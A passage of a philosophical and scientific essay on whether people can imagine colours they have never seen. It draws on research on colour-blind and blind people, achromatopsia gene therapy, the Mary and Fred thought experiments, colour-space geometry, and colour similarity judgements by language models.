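The papers match in daylight. If candlelight contains twice as much long-wavelength light as daylight does, the green paper still produces 2, but the red paper now produces (4 × 0.25) + 2 = 3. A person who moved both papers from the window to the candle could tell which was which.

This shows how dichromats might work out that something is red, but not that it comes to look red to them. As Newall says, nobody knows whether their visual systems use this information to produce an experience of red. Some of Nagel's subjects may also have had a weak third cone type, since he could not test their genes and the standard diagnosis relied on small patches.

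Interviews have the same problem. In *What is it like to be colour-blind?*, Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021) asked 17 people with deficient colour vision about their experience, with and without glasses that supposedly enhance colour. The study's screening test can't reliably separate dichromats from anomalous trichromats, who may see weak reds and greens, so a participant who described seeing red might not have been a dichromat.

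Dichromats are therefore a poor test of whether anyone can imagine a missing dimension of colour, because they may not lack that dimension entirely. People born blind or without any working cones are a better test.

### Colour circles from words alone

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, tested people's knowledge of which colours resemble each other. They asked people to rank all 36 pairs of nine hue names by similarity, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the rankings into maps. Colour-blind people's rankings of the names produced the ordinary colour circle. When they ranked samples of the colours, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green. They had therefore learned from other people that red and green are very different, even though the samples looked similar to them.

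People born blind did less well with the names. All of them fell outside the range of the people with normal colour vision, though some did as well as some of the colour-blind people. According to Marmor's *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (1978), an early version of the study included only six blind people. Their combined map had just two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool colours.

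Marmor repeated the test with 48 students. Sixteen had been blind since early infancy, 16 had lost their sight at an average age of about 15, and 16 were sighted. She told them to treat two colours as similar if they blended into each other. All three groups produced a colour circle, and the early-blind group differed only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

The group maps do not show how much individuals differed. A two-dimensional map explained 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 per cent in those of the early-blind. For individual early-blind students the figure ranged from 8 to 83 per cent. It was above 50 per cent for all the sighted students but for only 7 of the 16 early-blind students. Some people who have never seen colour know the colour circle about as well as sighted people do, but many know it only roughly.

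Most of the early-blind students said they had not used a rainbow or a colour wheel to do the task. They had learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Nine names also distinguish colours only very coarsely. Someone could learn from a few remarks that orange lies between red and yellow, but people rarely discuss the small differences between neighbouring blues that Hume's man relied on.

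Later research found that blind people's knowledge is uneven. In 2019 Kim, Elli and Bedny compared how blind and sighted people sorted animals by colour, size, shape and texture. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, the groups broadly agreed, with some notable differences. Both knew that elephants are larger than bears, for instance, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. The same paper describes research in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them.

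Blind people do better on questions about colour that they can answer by reasoning. Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how likely two objects of the same kind, such as two bananas or two pens, were to have the same colour. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the blind participants didn't always know that bananas were yellow, but their judgements about consistency matched those of sighted people, and they explained equally well why objects have the colours they do. They understood, for example, that a stop sign needs a standard colour but a pen doesn't.

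Even associations that seem to depend on how a colour looks may come partly from language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people, like sighted people, judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly. These studies measure knowledge of words, resemblances and associations, and a blind person could do well on them without imagining any colour.

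### Knut Nordby

The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was born without working cones, a condition called *achromatopsia*. He saw with his rods alone, so he could not tell wavelengths apart. He used colour words in his work. In his chapter *What is this thing you call color* (2006), he discussed whether a totally colour-blind person can know about colour.

In an earlier account of his own vision, published in 1990, Nordby said that his thorough theoretical knowledge of the physics of colour and the physiology of its receptors didn't help him understand what colours are really like. Nor did reading about the use of colour in art. His account concerns imagining colours, which the similarity tests don't measure. Nordby knew far more about colour than the students in Marmor's experiment, so his failure wasn't due to a lack of information.

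Shepard and Cooper also tested one person whose eyes worked only with rods, and whose ranking of the colour names was roughly normal. It therefore seems possible to know the colour circle without being able to imagine any of its hues. But Nordby's report is only one person's, and he could not have known for certain if he had succeeded in imagining red, because he had nothing to compare the image with.

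Nordby's greys may not have looked like ours. A trichromat's grey is a colour without red, green, yellow or blue, but Nordby had never experienced those hues and so could not contrast grey with them. *What Is Visual and Phenomenal but Concerns Neither Hue Nor Shade?* disputes the comparison between vision like his and a trichromat's vision at night, and considers what a visual experience that was neither coloured nor black and white would be like. If Nordby's experience was of that kind, it differed from ours in more than its lack of hues.

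### First signals from working cones

Gene therapy can now make some cones work in people with achromatopsia. McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues studied four patients who had been treated in one eye and could compare it with the other (*Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, 2023).

The patients reported no dramatic change in their vision, and standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision. But they consistently said that red objects on a dark background looked different from before, so the researchers designed their own tests. Each colour looked about equally light to both eyes, but the patients could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye. They were slow to find it among other items, which suggests that the colour didn't stand out much.

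A working cone should make the most difference to seeing red, because rods hardly respond to long wavelengths. According to Glance (2023), the patients said that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background". Drug Discovery News reports that one patient told McKyton it seemed to be on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension".

These people had heard the word "red" all their lives, but they described what they newly saw in terms of light and depth, which they already knew from experience. The reports don't suggest that any of them recognised a colour they had imagined. Their descriptions also give some support to the idea that a tetrachromat's extra signal may look like a glow or sheen rather than a new hue.

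However, the patients may not have been seeing red as trichromats do. McKyton and colleagues conclude that the patients perceive colour in a different and very limited way. One possible reason, according to ScienceAlert, is that the rods stay active in bright light and interfere with the cones' signals. Another is that the visual cortex had gone without colour signals for too long. The researchers tested the patients one to three years after treatment, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports little sign that their brains had adapted. The treated squirrel monkeys did much better, but they already had two working cone types and could see some colour.

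Other trials have also had limited effects on colour vision. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* (2022), two of four treated children, aged 10 to 15, showed new cone signals in the visual cortex. This is good evidence that the signals reached the brain, but it does not establish how anything looked to the children. A 2024 review, *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, describes a trial in which six of 23 participants showed some improvement on measures of colour vision.

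None of these studies of colour-blind, blind or treated people shows that anyone has imagined a hue without first seeing it, but none tested for this, so it may still be possible. Researchers could ask patients to imagine red and blue before treatment, then show them the two colours afterwards, unlabelled and equally light, and ask which is which. Patients who had imagined the colours correctly should recognise them without help. But patients who had learned only the words and resemblances might also answer correctly by using a clue, such as red seeming warmer, so a correct answer would need careful checking. Current treatments restore too little colour vision for such a test to work.

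## Whether knowing the structure could let someone imagine a new hue

Knut Nordby knew a great deal about how colours relate to one another, but he said this didn't help him understand what they are like. He may not have been very good at imagining things, or it may be that nobody can work out the look of a colour they have never seen from the relations between colours. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly through thought experiments about people who know far more than Nordby did.

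### Fred and Mary

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) describes a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he sorts them into exactly the same groups after the blindfold comes off. Fred says the groups have different colours, which he calls red₁ and red₂, and that he uses the word "red" for both only to fit in with other people. To him they differ as much as yellow and blue, and he has concluded that everyone else is colour-blind to the difference.

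Jackson asks what the extra colour is like. He thinks we wouldn't know even if we learned how Fred's eyes and brain respond to light and everything Fred says and does about colours. He imagines surgeons transplanting Fred's visual system into someone else after Fred's death. Jackson argues that people would be excited to find out what Fred had been seeing, so they can't have known it already.

Mary is the better-known example. She is a brilliant scientist who learns all the physical facts about colour vision from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. Jackson found it obvious that she would learn something when she first saw colours, and concluded that *physicalism*, the view that all correct information is physical information, is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* counts nine controversial assumptions in arguments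 of this kind. Jackson later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he says that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical facts. But that deduction may be beyond any human, so Mary might be unable to picture red even if physicalism is true.

Imagining red is also easier for Mary than imagining Fred's extra hue is for us. Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, points out that a woman with normal vision would see colours in her dreams and whenever she rubbed her eyes, even in a black-and-white room. He therefore changes the story so that Mary is completely colour-blind until she has an operation. In the original story, Mary's brain can already produce an experience of red, and she only lacks a way to call it up at will, whereas a trichromat's brain may be unable to produce Fred's extra hue at all.

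Thompson is also more precise than Jackson about what Fred sees. Fred's colour vision has an additional dimension, so his red₂ must be a whole category of hue, with pale, dark and vivid members, and not just a finer shade of red. This makes it different from Hume's missing shade of blue, which a person with normal vision could see. Thompson adds that this category might have a missing shade of its own, which even Fred couldn't tell apart from its neighbours.

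### Bats and abilities

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered whether imagination could tell us what it is like to perceive by echolocation. In a passage that Kind quotes at length in *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), Nagel says that a person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that this tells them at most what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat. Imagination has to draw on a person's own experience, and Nagel thinks that no adding to, subtracting from or modifying that experience will produce the bat's. Newall applies Nagel's description to the new hues of tetrachromats, which he says trichromats cannot imagine.

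Nagel's list of operations resembles Hume's, but Hume thought his own were enough for everything except the missing shade. Nagel doesn't say how different an experience has to be before his operations fail. Jackson takes him to mean that we can work out an unseen blue from other blues, but not a bat's experience, because bats are too unlike us. Jackson himself argues that if all the facts about Fred's experience were physical, anyone who knew all the physical facts would already know what the extra hue is like, without having to imagine it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how well people can extrapolate.

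This assumes that knowing what a colour is like means having information about it. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argues that it means being able to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. On his view, Mary gains these abilities when she first sees red, just as a child can learn to whistle without learning any new facts about whistling. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that most readers take Lewis to deny that she gains factual knowledge of any kind, because they overlook his special use of "information". For Lewis, information rules out possibilities that were open before, and seeing red doesn't do that for Mary.

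Lewis's view explains why studying the structure of colour space might leave someone unable to picture a colour, since lessons provide facts and not abilities. It doesn't show that only experience can provide those abilities. According to Kind, Lewis called experience the best, or perhaps the only, way to learn what an experience is like, and his view makes exceptions for neurosurgery and magic. *Knowing What It Is Like* describes a tension between two plausible claims, that knowing what something is like requires experiencing it and that a person who knows what it is like must know an answer to the question "What is it like?" If a good enough answer could be put into words, experience might not be necessary.

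Kind objects in *Mary's Powers of Imagination* that Mary can imagine red before she leaves the room, though she will probably get it wrong. A pregnant woman may picture her baby with much less hair than he turns out to have, but she has still imagined him, because she meant to. Likewise, if Mary tries to picture red and pictures grey instead, she has still imagined red, but inaccurately.

This is a fair point about the ordinary word "imagine", but it makes the task too easy, because anyone could imagine a new hue just by meaning to. It is harder to imagine the hue correctly. Kind discusses a test proposed by the philosopher D. H. Mellor, under which someone has imagined an experience correctly if the image lets them recognise the experience when they have it. A person who imagines that sugar tastes like salt fails this test because the image won't help them recognise the taste of sugar.

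### Building up from nearby experiences

Kind thinks philosophers have underestimated what imagination can do. For example, someone who has walked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can combine and adjust these experiences to find out what a new trail would be like. Kind calls this *imaginative scaffolding* and argues that it also works for much less familiar experiences, such as a parent's love for a child. In *Bridging the Divide* (2021), she also addresses pessimism about whether people can imagine lives very different from their own.

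Kind mainly argues that imagining is a skill. The animal scientist Temple Grandin tests equipment for handling cattle in her mind, with animals of different sizes and in different weather, before anyone builds it. The origami artist Satoshi Kamiya designed a dragon with a thousand overlapping scales by picturing it finished and then unfolding it in his head. These feats are possible even though most people couldn't do either. Kind suspects that many people who say they can't imagine parental love have tried for only a few minutes, which is too short a time to learn a skill such as juggling.

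That is a good reason not to treat a quick failure as proof that something is unimaginable. But Grandin and Kamiya work with familiar shapes and movements, and neither has to imagine a quality they have never experienced. Parental love has many parts, and a person may have felt some of them in other kinds of love. Kind suggests that even the taste of durian, which most people find unlike anything else, might have parts that a skilled imaginer could imagine one at a time.

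A colour doesn't seem to have parts like these. Kind borrows a possible answer from Paul Churchland, who compares colours to musical chords. An untrained listener hears a chord as a single sound, while a trained musician can pick out the notes and imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes. Perhaps colours also have parts that people haven't yet learned to notice, and Mary could imagine red by combining them.

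For this to work, the parts of the new colour must already be present in familiar ones. The musician can imagine the new chord because they know how its notes sound. Mary would have to find the parts of red in her blacks, whites and greys, and a trichromat would have to find the parts of Fred's hue in ordinary colours. There is no evidence that these familiar colours contain such parts. Kind admits that her argument contains many "ifs" and that Mary may remain an exception. She also thinks it unlikely that we can imagine having an electromagnetic sense.

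Skill might not be enough even where the material is available, and Hume's man might still picture the wrong shade of blue. *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* sets out to "dampen enthusiasm" for the idea that imagination has a special power to provide knowledge, especially of concrete facts that people normally have to perceive.

### What the known colours determine

We can state exactly how a missing shade differs from a new hue. Assume that distances in colour space behave as they do in ordinary geometry. In a row of blues that differ only in lightness, the shade 5 units from both lightness 40 and lightness 50 must have lightness 45. In the full three-dimensional space, the distances from four known colours locate any other colour, provided the four don't lie in one plane. Hume's man also has the material he needs to imagine the missing shade, since it is blue like its neighbours.

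To include a tetrachromat's colours, we have to give every colour a fourth coordinate, *w*. Suppose that familiar colours look the same to her as to us, and that *w* is 0 for all of them. If a trichromat starts from two familiar colours and moves any proportion *t* of the way from the first to the second, the new coordinate of the result is

*w* = (1 − *t*) × 0 + *t* × 0 = 0

So *w* stays at 0 in both interpolation (*t* between 0 and 1) and extrapolation (*t* greater than 1). Repeating the process with the newly imagined colours never produces a new hue, however many times someone does it. Small steps don't help either, because even the faintest tint of the new hue has a nonzero *w*. Imaginative scaffolding therefore needs at least one experience from outside the familiar space, which a trichromat doesn't have.

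The tetrachromat could tell us how far her new colours are from familiar ones. Suppose that one of them, N, is 4 units from a certain orange, straight along the new axis. A familiar yellow is 3 units from the same orange. The distance from N to the yellow is then

√(3² + 4²) = 5

If N were 4 units from the orange in the opposite direction, the distance would be √(3² + (−4)²), which is also 5. N's distance from every other familiar colour would also stay the same, because squaring removes the minus sign. From the known colours alone, we can learn only where the new axis starts. Her help also lets us work out how far along the axis N lies, but not in which direction.

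Replacing every *w* with −*w* flips the axis without changing the distance between any two colours. Suppose two tetrachromats see familiar colours alike, but when the fourth cone responds strongly, the first woman sees a hue P and the second sees its opposite, Q. When it responds weakly, the hues are swapped. They would agree about how similar any two objects looked, so someone who had memorised all their judgements couldn't tell which woman saw which hue.

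Real colour spaces are less symmetrical than this. Yellow is most vivid when it is light and blue when it is fairly dark, so swapping them would change some distances. The new axis might be lopsided too. If it extended 10 units in one direction and 6 in the other, we could distinguish the two ends and agree to call the hue at the longer end P.

This would help someone name colours once they could see them. *Why Do Colours Look The Way They Do?* discusses whether Mary could tell which colour is which after seeing them, and she would have to rely on asymmetries like this to do so. They don't help anyone picture P before seeing it. The distances are compatible with the longer end of the axis having an entirely different hue, R, with the same relations to every other colour.

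The relabelling argument, unlike the flipping argument, works even if the axis is lopsided. But it assumes that P and R could be different qualities with exactly the same relations. Someone who believes that a quality is nothing more than its place in a structure will reply that P and R are the same hue.

### Whether a quality is nothing but its place

Thompson comes close to this reply when he answers the objection that the idea of a new hue makes no sense. According to the objection, the circle of hues is closed, so there is nowhere to insert another. The philosopher Bernard Harrison concluded that a quality with no place among the colours we perceive is not a colour. Thompson answers that a new hue would belong to a different colour space, which must contain part of ours. A series of resembling colours would have to lead from, say, red to the new hue. Without this connection, we might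 just as well call what Fred sees a shimmer as a colour.

Thompson then imagines what a complete study of Fred would reveal. Fred might say that one of his new hues was warm and seemed to advance, like red and yellow, and that its opposite was cool and seemed to recede. Experimenters could count the noticeable steps from each new hue to red, green, yellow and blue. They might also find *ternary* hues, which combine three elementary hues, whereas orange combines two. Physiologists could trace the signals from Fred's extra cones, and the two groups of tomatoes might reflect different amounts of ultraviolet light.

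Thompson counts much of this as knowledge of how the colours look to Fred and asks what is missing. The usual answer is the *intrinsic* character of each hue, a simple quality that it has regardless of its relations to other colours. Thompson rejects this answer because he thinks we could make sense of a new hue only by describing its relations, and because colours are not simple, since they vary in hue, saturation and lightness and may have other hues as components. He adds that nobody knows what a complete science would contain, so Jackson can't be sure it would leave out what Fred's colours are like.

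Thompson is right that we could learn a lot about Fred's colours, and a report that one hue was warm might tell us which end of the axis was which. But a quality can need certain relations to count as a colour without consisting only of relations, just as a goalkeeper needs a team but is more than her position in it. Thompson leaves open how far relations make colours what they are. He also grants that we might in some sense learn something by acquiring Fred's vision, though he doubts that it would be a fact about a simple inner object. We don't know what a complete science would contain, which is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't give anyone a way to imagine Fred's hue now.

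The stronger view, that a quality is nothing but its place in a structure, explains why orange has to resemble red and yellow more than blue, since a hue that didn't would not be orange. However, very different qualities can have similar structures. Greys can be ordered from dark to light, and tones from quiet to loud. We could pair each grey with a loudness so that equal steps in one matched equal steps in the other, but a grey still wouldn't look the way a tone sounds.

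A defender can reply that the whole structure matters, and that greys, unlike tones, lie next to pale blues and pinks. But the more relations the defender uses to define a quality, the more differences in structure would make it a different quality. Thompson cites an argument by C. L. Hardin that two colours could be five noticeable steps apart for one observer and seven for another and still be the same two colours. If so, not every relation is essential. Thompson also suggests that blue can't depend on its resemblance to green, because some dichromats presumably see blue but not green. This evidence is weaker because what dichromats see is disputed.

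Another difficulty is that if the new axis is perfectly symmetrical, P and Q have matching relations to everything else. If relations are all there is, it is hard to see what makes them two qualities, yet a tetrachromat would see at once that they differ. The defender could compare them to the numbers *i* and −*i*. Both give −1 when squared, and exchanging them everywhere leaves all the rules of arithmetic intact, but they are still two numbers. Similarly, P and Q could be two places that we cannot distinguish by any description. The defender would then have to say that there is no fact about whether the two tetrachromats see the same hue when they look at the same tomato. This is consistent, but few people would accept the same claim about red and green.

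On the other side, Thompson quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who finds it self-evident that qualities are intrinsic and says this is almost impossible to argue for. Thompson is right to distrust an intuition that comes with no argument. The objections cast doubt on the view that qualities are only places in a structure, but they don't refute it.

### Understanding a fourth dimension without seeing it

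Even if the view is true, knowing the structure may not be enough to imagine the hue. Geometry shows why. A *hypersphere* is the four-dimensional counterpart of a sphere, and one with a radius of 1 consists of all the points that satisfy

*x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *w*² = 1

A hypersphere has no quality that its equation leaves out. Martins (2016) says in *Why are we not able to see beyond three dimensions?* that people can understand hyperspheres fairly well, and even manipulate them, but still can't see one as they see a sphere.

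Martins mentions one trick, using time as the extra dimension. Where *w* is 0, a slice through the hypersphere is an ordinary sphere with a radius of 1. Where *w* is 0.6, the radius is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, and where *w* is 1, the slice is a single point. A person can therefore picture a ball that shrinks and vanishes. This sequence contains all the information, but the person is still picturing a series of spheres.

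A trichromat could use the same trick for colour by imagining each orange with a faint hum that gets louder as *w* increases. This might help them remember which oranges a tetrachromat can tell apart, but it wouldn't show them how those oranges look to her. Martins makes a similar comparison with the squirrel monkeys that gained a third cone type. He thinks nobody could have explained the new colours to them beforehand, and that seeing such colours for the first time is probably one of the closest things we can think of to seeing a fourth dimension.

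So a person who knows the complete structure may still be unable to imagine the new hue. If there is more to a quality than its relations to other qualities, they lack information about the quality itself. In either case, they also need a brain that can enter the right state and a way to put it in that state.

### Dennett's Mary and his robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks complete knowledge would be enough. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagines that Mary's captors try to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. Mary isn't fooled, because she has already worked out exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her, including the thoughts they would prompt, and she recognises her reaction to blue. Dennett says people find this incredible because they picture someone who knows a great deal about colour, when Mary is supposed to know everything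 physical about it.

To do this, Mary needs a complete account of her own reactions and the ability to notice them. But she names the blue only after seeing it, so her success shows that she could recognise a colour by inference, which doesn't require having pictured it beforehand. Dennett would reply that there is nothing to know about blue beyond these reactions, which is again a claim about what qualities are.

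His robot version, in *What RoboMary Knows*, deals more directly with imagining. Robots of RoboMary's model normally see in colour, but she has black-and-white cameras. She studies how the other robots respond to objects and writes a program that adds the right colours to her own images. In a harder version, her colour system is locked, so she can't use this program. She builds a simulation of herself without the lock and works out what state it would enter if it saw a ripe tomato. She then puts herself into that state, and Dennett says she now knows what it is like to see red.

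According to *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), the flaw in this argument concerns the central claim of *functionalism*, that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. The objection depends on whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in. If he is right, a robot that has all the same reactions lacks nothing; otherwise, it might still lack the quality of the experience.

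Even if we accept functionalism, the argument has a more practical limitation. RoboMary succeeds because of what she knows and because she can set her internal states directly, which people can do only to a small extent. Picturing a lemon may put the visual system into a state somewhat like seeing one, but nobody can calculate a pattern of activity across millions of nerve cells and then adopt it at will.

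If Mary's visual system is normal, she at least has cells that could produce the pattern for red. A trichromat trying to imagine Fred's hue might not have cells that could carry a fourth independent signal. The brain may have spare capacity for another dimension of color, as Kotani and Ng's simulated cortex did. But the simulated cortex needed new signals from the eye to use that capacity, and there is no evidence that imagination could replace those signals.

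### Which steps have a route

There is a known way to imagine the missing shade, because the neighbouring shades determine its position and are themselves blue. The same method works slightly beyond the range of familiar colours, for a teal as saturated as olo, but with larger errors.

Reddish green is harder to classify. It needs no quality beyond red and green, so the sort of practice Kind recommends might be worth trying, but practice won't help if the visual system can't represent the two combined.

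There is no known way to reach a new hue by imagination alone. Combining familiar colours never produces a colour outside the familiar range, and a description of the structure doesn't put anyone's brain into the right state. New cones or artificial stimulation might, but the person would then be seeing the hue rather than working it out. This doesn't prove that imagining a new hue is impossible. A trichromat who claimed to have imagined red₂ could still pass Mellor's test by acquiring Fred's kind of vision and recognising red₂ on sight.

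## Unimaginable qualities, human concepts and machines

People who can't picture a new hue can still think about it. Philosophers have debated Fred's extra colour since 1982 without seeing it. Having a concept of a quality seems to require less than imagining it, but philosophers dispute how much less. This matters most for qualities that no human could picture, which may include those of machines, if machines have any.

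### Thinking about a hue without picturing it

Suppose that cDa29, who passed the three-flash test, sees a new hue in pure orange light. The simplest way for a trichromat to think about it is by description, as "the hue that cDa29 sees at 590 nanometres and trichromats don't". This works like "the tallest person in Norway", which picks someone out even for speakers who don't know who that is. But if the orange light looks different to cDa29 only because it is more saturated than the mixture, the description refers to nothing.

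A trichromat can also talk about a hue that only a tetrachromat sees by deferring to her. Suppose she calls the hue "vell". A trichromat who picks up the word can use it to mean whatever she means by it, ask her whether a certain grey paint contains vell, and remember the answer. The word would still refer to the hue even if trichromats described it wrongly. If they believed that vell appears at 590 nanometres and she later discovered that it appears at 580 instead, their belief would have been false, but it would still have been about vell.

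A trichromat could also think of vell by its place in a structure, as the colour 4 units from a certain orange along an axis on which familiar colours don't vary. If the axis is symmetrical, this description fits two hues, but cDa29 could show which one she meant by pointing to a sample. A trichromat can even reason about vell, for instance by working out that two colours on an ordinary screen that match for trichromats can't differ in vell for her.

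### Sharing a concept without the experience

Many philosophers think that such thoughts are poor substitutes for the concept that someone who sees vell has. On their view, that person has a *phenomenal concept* of vell, a way of thinking of the quality by what it is like, and people normally acquire such a concept only by having the experience. Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, quotes several defenders of this view, including Ned Block, who holds that these concepts rest on cases where a person uses an experience to think about that very experience. Block and others allow the missing shade of blue as an exception to the requirement of having the experience.

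Physicalists have used phenomenal concepts to answer Jackson's argument about Mary. They say that when she first sees red, she gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Samuel Clemens was a writer can learn that Mark Twain was a writer, although the same fact makes both beliefs true.

Ball denies that there are any phenomenal concepts. Michael Tye, who had once defended them, reached the same conclusion in the same year. Ball builds on examples from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam couldn't tell a beech from an elm, yet he could believe that there were elms in the park. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, and he accepts his doctor's correction. If he had meant some other disease that affects both joints and thighs, his belief could have been true, and he would have told the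 doctor that they were using the word differently. People can therefore have a concept of something they know little about or are wrong about, because they rely on others who use the word.

Mary can do the same in her black-and-white room. Like people outside, she can believe that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red, and that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. After her release, she can say that she used to wonder what it was like to see red and now knows, which makes sense only if her wondering and her knowing involve the same concept. Ball adds that a new concept would bring many new beliefs. She would learn, for instance, that what it is like to see red is not a number, but she would hardly find this surprising.

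Block has argued that "red" can't express a phenomenal concept, because everyone shares the word but red might look different to different people. Ball answers that anyone can name the quality they are attending to, and that others can then learn the name, as trichromats might learn "vell". Block himself introduces "Q" as a name for how his present pain feels.

A more serious objection, which Ball credits to David Chalmers and an anonymous referee, is that Mary has the concept only by deference, and that only people who have seen red have it fully. Ball replies by imagining a Mary who has no one to defer to. She works out from her own research that a certain brain state must produce some experience, and names that experience before she has ever been in the state. He also argues that a partial grasp of a concept doesn't normally stop people from learning. Burge's patient can find out from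 his doctor that arthritis affects only joints, so Mary should be able to learn about red from a reliable witness. Torin Alter defended phenomenal concepts by appealing to *mastery* of a concept rather than mere possession, and Ball replied in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that no such appeal could succeed.

Ball's arguments make it very plausible that a trichromat and cDa29 could share beliefs about vell. His comparison with the doctor is less convincing. The doctor can state what the patient lacks, but nobody has found a sentence that states what Mary lacks. Putnam could have learned to recognise beeches from a field guide, whereas a trichromat who knew every fact about vell would still have to ask cDa29, or use an instrument, to find out whether a new paint contained it. Ball leaves open what Mary gains when she sees red, but mentions Lewis's view that she gains abilities as one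 option. On that view, she can have the same concept as everyone else before she sees red and still be unable to picture what it refers to.

Conversely, a person can see a colour without knowing which colour it is. Martine Nida-Rümelin's Marianna leaves her colourless room for one splashed with unlabelled paint, where she sees red for the first time but doesn't know that it is red. A trichromat who gained a fourth cone type would likewise see vell without knowing that it was vell until cDa29 pointed it out.

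### A scale of reach

We can sort qualities by what it would take for a human to imagine them.

1. *Within reach.* Nobody has imagined the quality yet, but someone could do so with the experience and abilities they have. Examples are the missing blue, if Hume is right, and perhaps a teal slightly more saturated than any the person has seen.

2. *Within reach after a bodily change.* A person with a new cone type might see vell and could then remember and imagine it. For Knut Nordby, who had no working cones, red was in this group.

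3. *Describable only.* No human brain could produce the quality, but people can say how it relates to other qualities. A hue seen by a creature with a hundred dimensions of colour would probably be an example.

4. *Beyond description.* No human can single the quality out, even by its relations to others.

People can say a lot about colours they can't picture, such as those seen by the creature with a hundred colour dimensions. If two of its colours differ by 1 unit in every dimension, the distance between them is √(100 × 1²) = 10, so they look as different to the creature as two greys 10 units of lightness apart.

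It is hard to say how much a person's body can change before they no longer count as human. Someone with one extra pigment is clearly still human. To hear echoes as a bat does, a person might need much of a bat's brain, and then it would be unclear whether a human was imagining the bat's experience or the surgery had produced another bat. Nobody knows how many dimensions of colour a human brain could handle, so some qualities that we seem able to describe but not imagine may turn out to require only a new receptor and practice.

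Descriptions also become less informative by degrees. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) discuss AI systems whose outputs might have meanings that match none of ours, and suggest that we might find similar enough meanings of our own. They also imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its methods, so that its maps become less and less like ours. Their subject is meaning, but the point also applies to experience. The comparison "vell is to orange as red is to yellow" is helpful because everyone knows how red changes yellow. A similar comparison for the creature's ninetieth dimension would tell us little more than that the dimension exists.

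### Qualities beyond description

Giving an example of an indescribable quality is awkward because saying which quality we mean already describes it. At best, we can describe a group of qualities without being able to single out any member. Suppose a creature lives too far away for any signal from it to reach us. It has one sense, whose qualities form a perfectly even ring and resemble nothing in human experience. This describes the ring, but every point on it is related to the others in the same way, so describing those relations can't single out one point. We also can't point to a sample, as we could with cDa29.

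Another argument is that there may be more qualities than descriptions. Every written description is a finite string of letters, so we could list them all, starting with the shortest. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can cover every point on a continuous line. If qualities vary continuously, most of them must lack a description of their own. This would include most shades of blue, though we can use samples for those instead. But brains may produce only a limited number of different qualities along each dimension. If there were 200 shades between two blues, we could label them with the numbers from 1 to 200.

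Both arguments show at most that some qualities are beyond description. They can't show that a particular quality is, since we would have to single it out first. Repeated failure to describe a quality is also weak evidence that it can't be described. In 1748, for example, Hume couldn't have described vell as the hue a person sees with the help of a hybrid cone pigment, because nobody knew that cones had pigments. To show that a particular kind of quality belonged in the last group, we would need a theory of what determines an experience's quality, and a proof that no human description could capture it. No such theory is generally accepted.

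### Colour similarity in language models

The same questions are harder to answer for machines. Large language models are a useful case because they learn about colours largely or entirely from text, as people born blind learn about them from conversation. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that text-only models partly recover the arrangement of colours in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compared people's similarity judgements with those of GPT models. For 23 colours, the correlation was as high as 0.8.

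A high correlation may show only that a model groups reds with reds and blues with blues. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, therefore used a stricter test. They had ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same colours as web colour codes and asked how different each pair was, on a scale from 0 to 7. They then used an algorithm to match the people's colours with the models' using only the differences, without labels.

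A small example shows how this works. Suppose that people rate red and orange as 2 apart, orange and blue as 6, and red and blue as 7. A model gives three unlabelled colours A, B and C the differences AB = 2.1, BC = 6.2 and AC = 6.9. If A is red, B is orange and C is blue, the squared errors add up to

(2 − 2.1)² + (6 − 6.2)² + (7 − 6.9)² = 0.06

If A is orange and B is red, they add up to

(2 − 2.1)² + (6 − 6.9)² + (7 − 6.2)² = 1.46

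The algorithm would choose the pairing with the smaller error, which in this case is the correct one. With 93 colours it has 4,278 differences to fit, and random pairing would get only about 1 per cent of the colours right. The results of comparing each set of judgements with those of people with normal colour vision were:

| Compared with normal colour vision | Correlation | Colours correctly paired |
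|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
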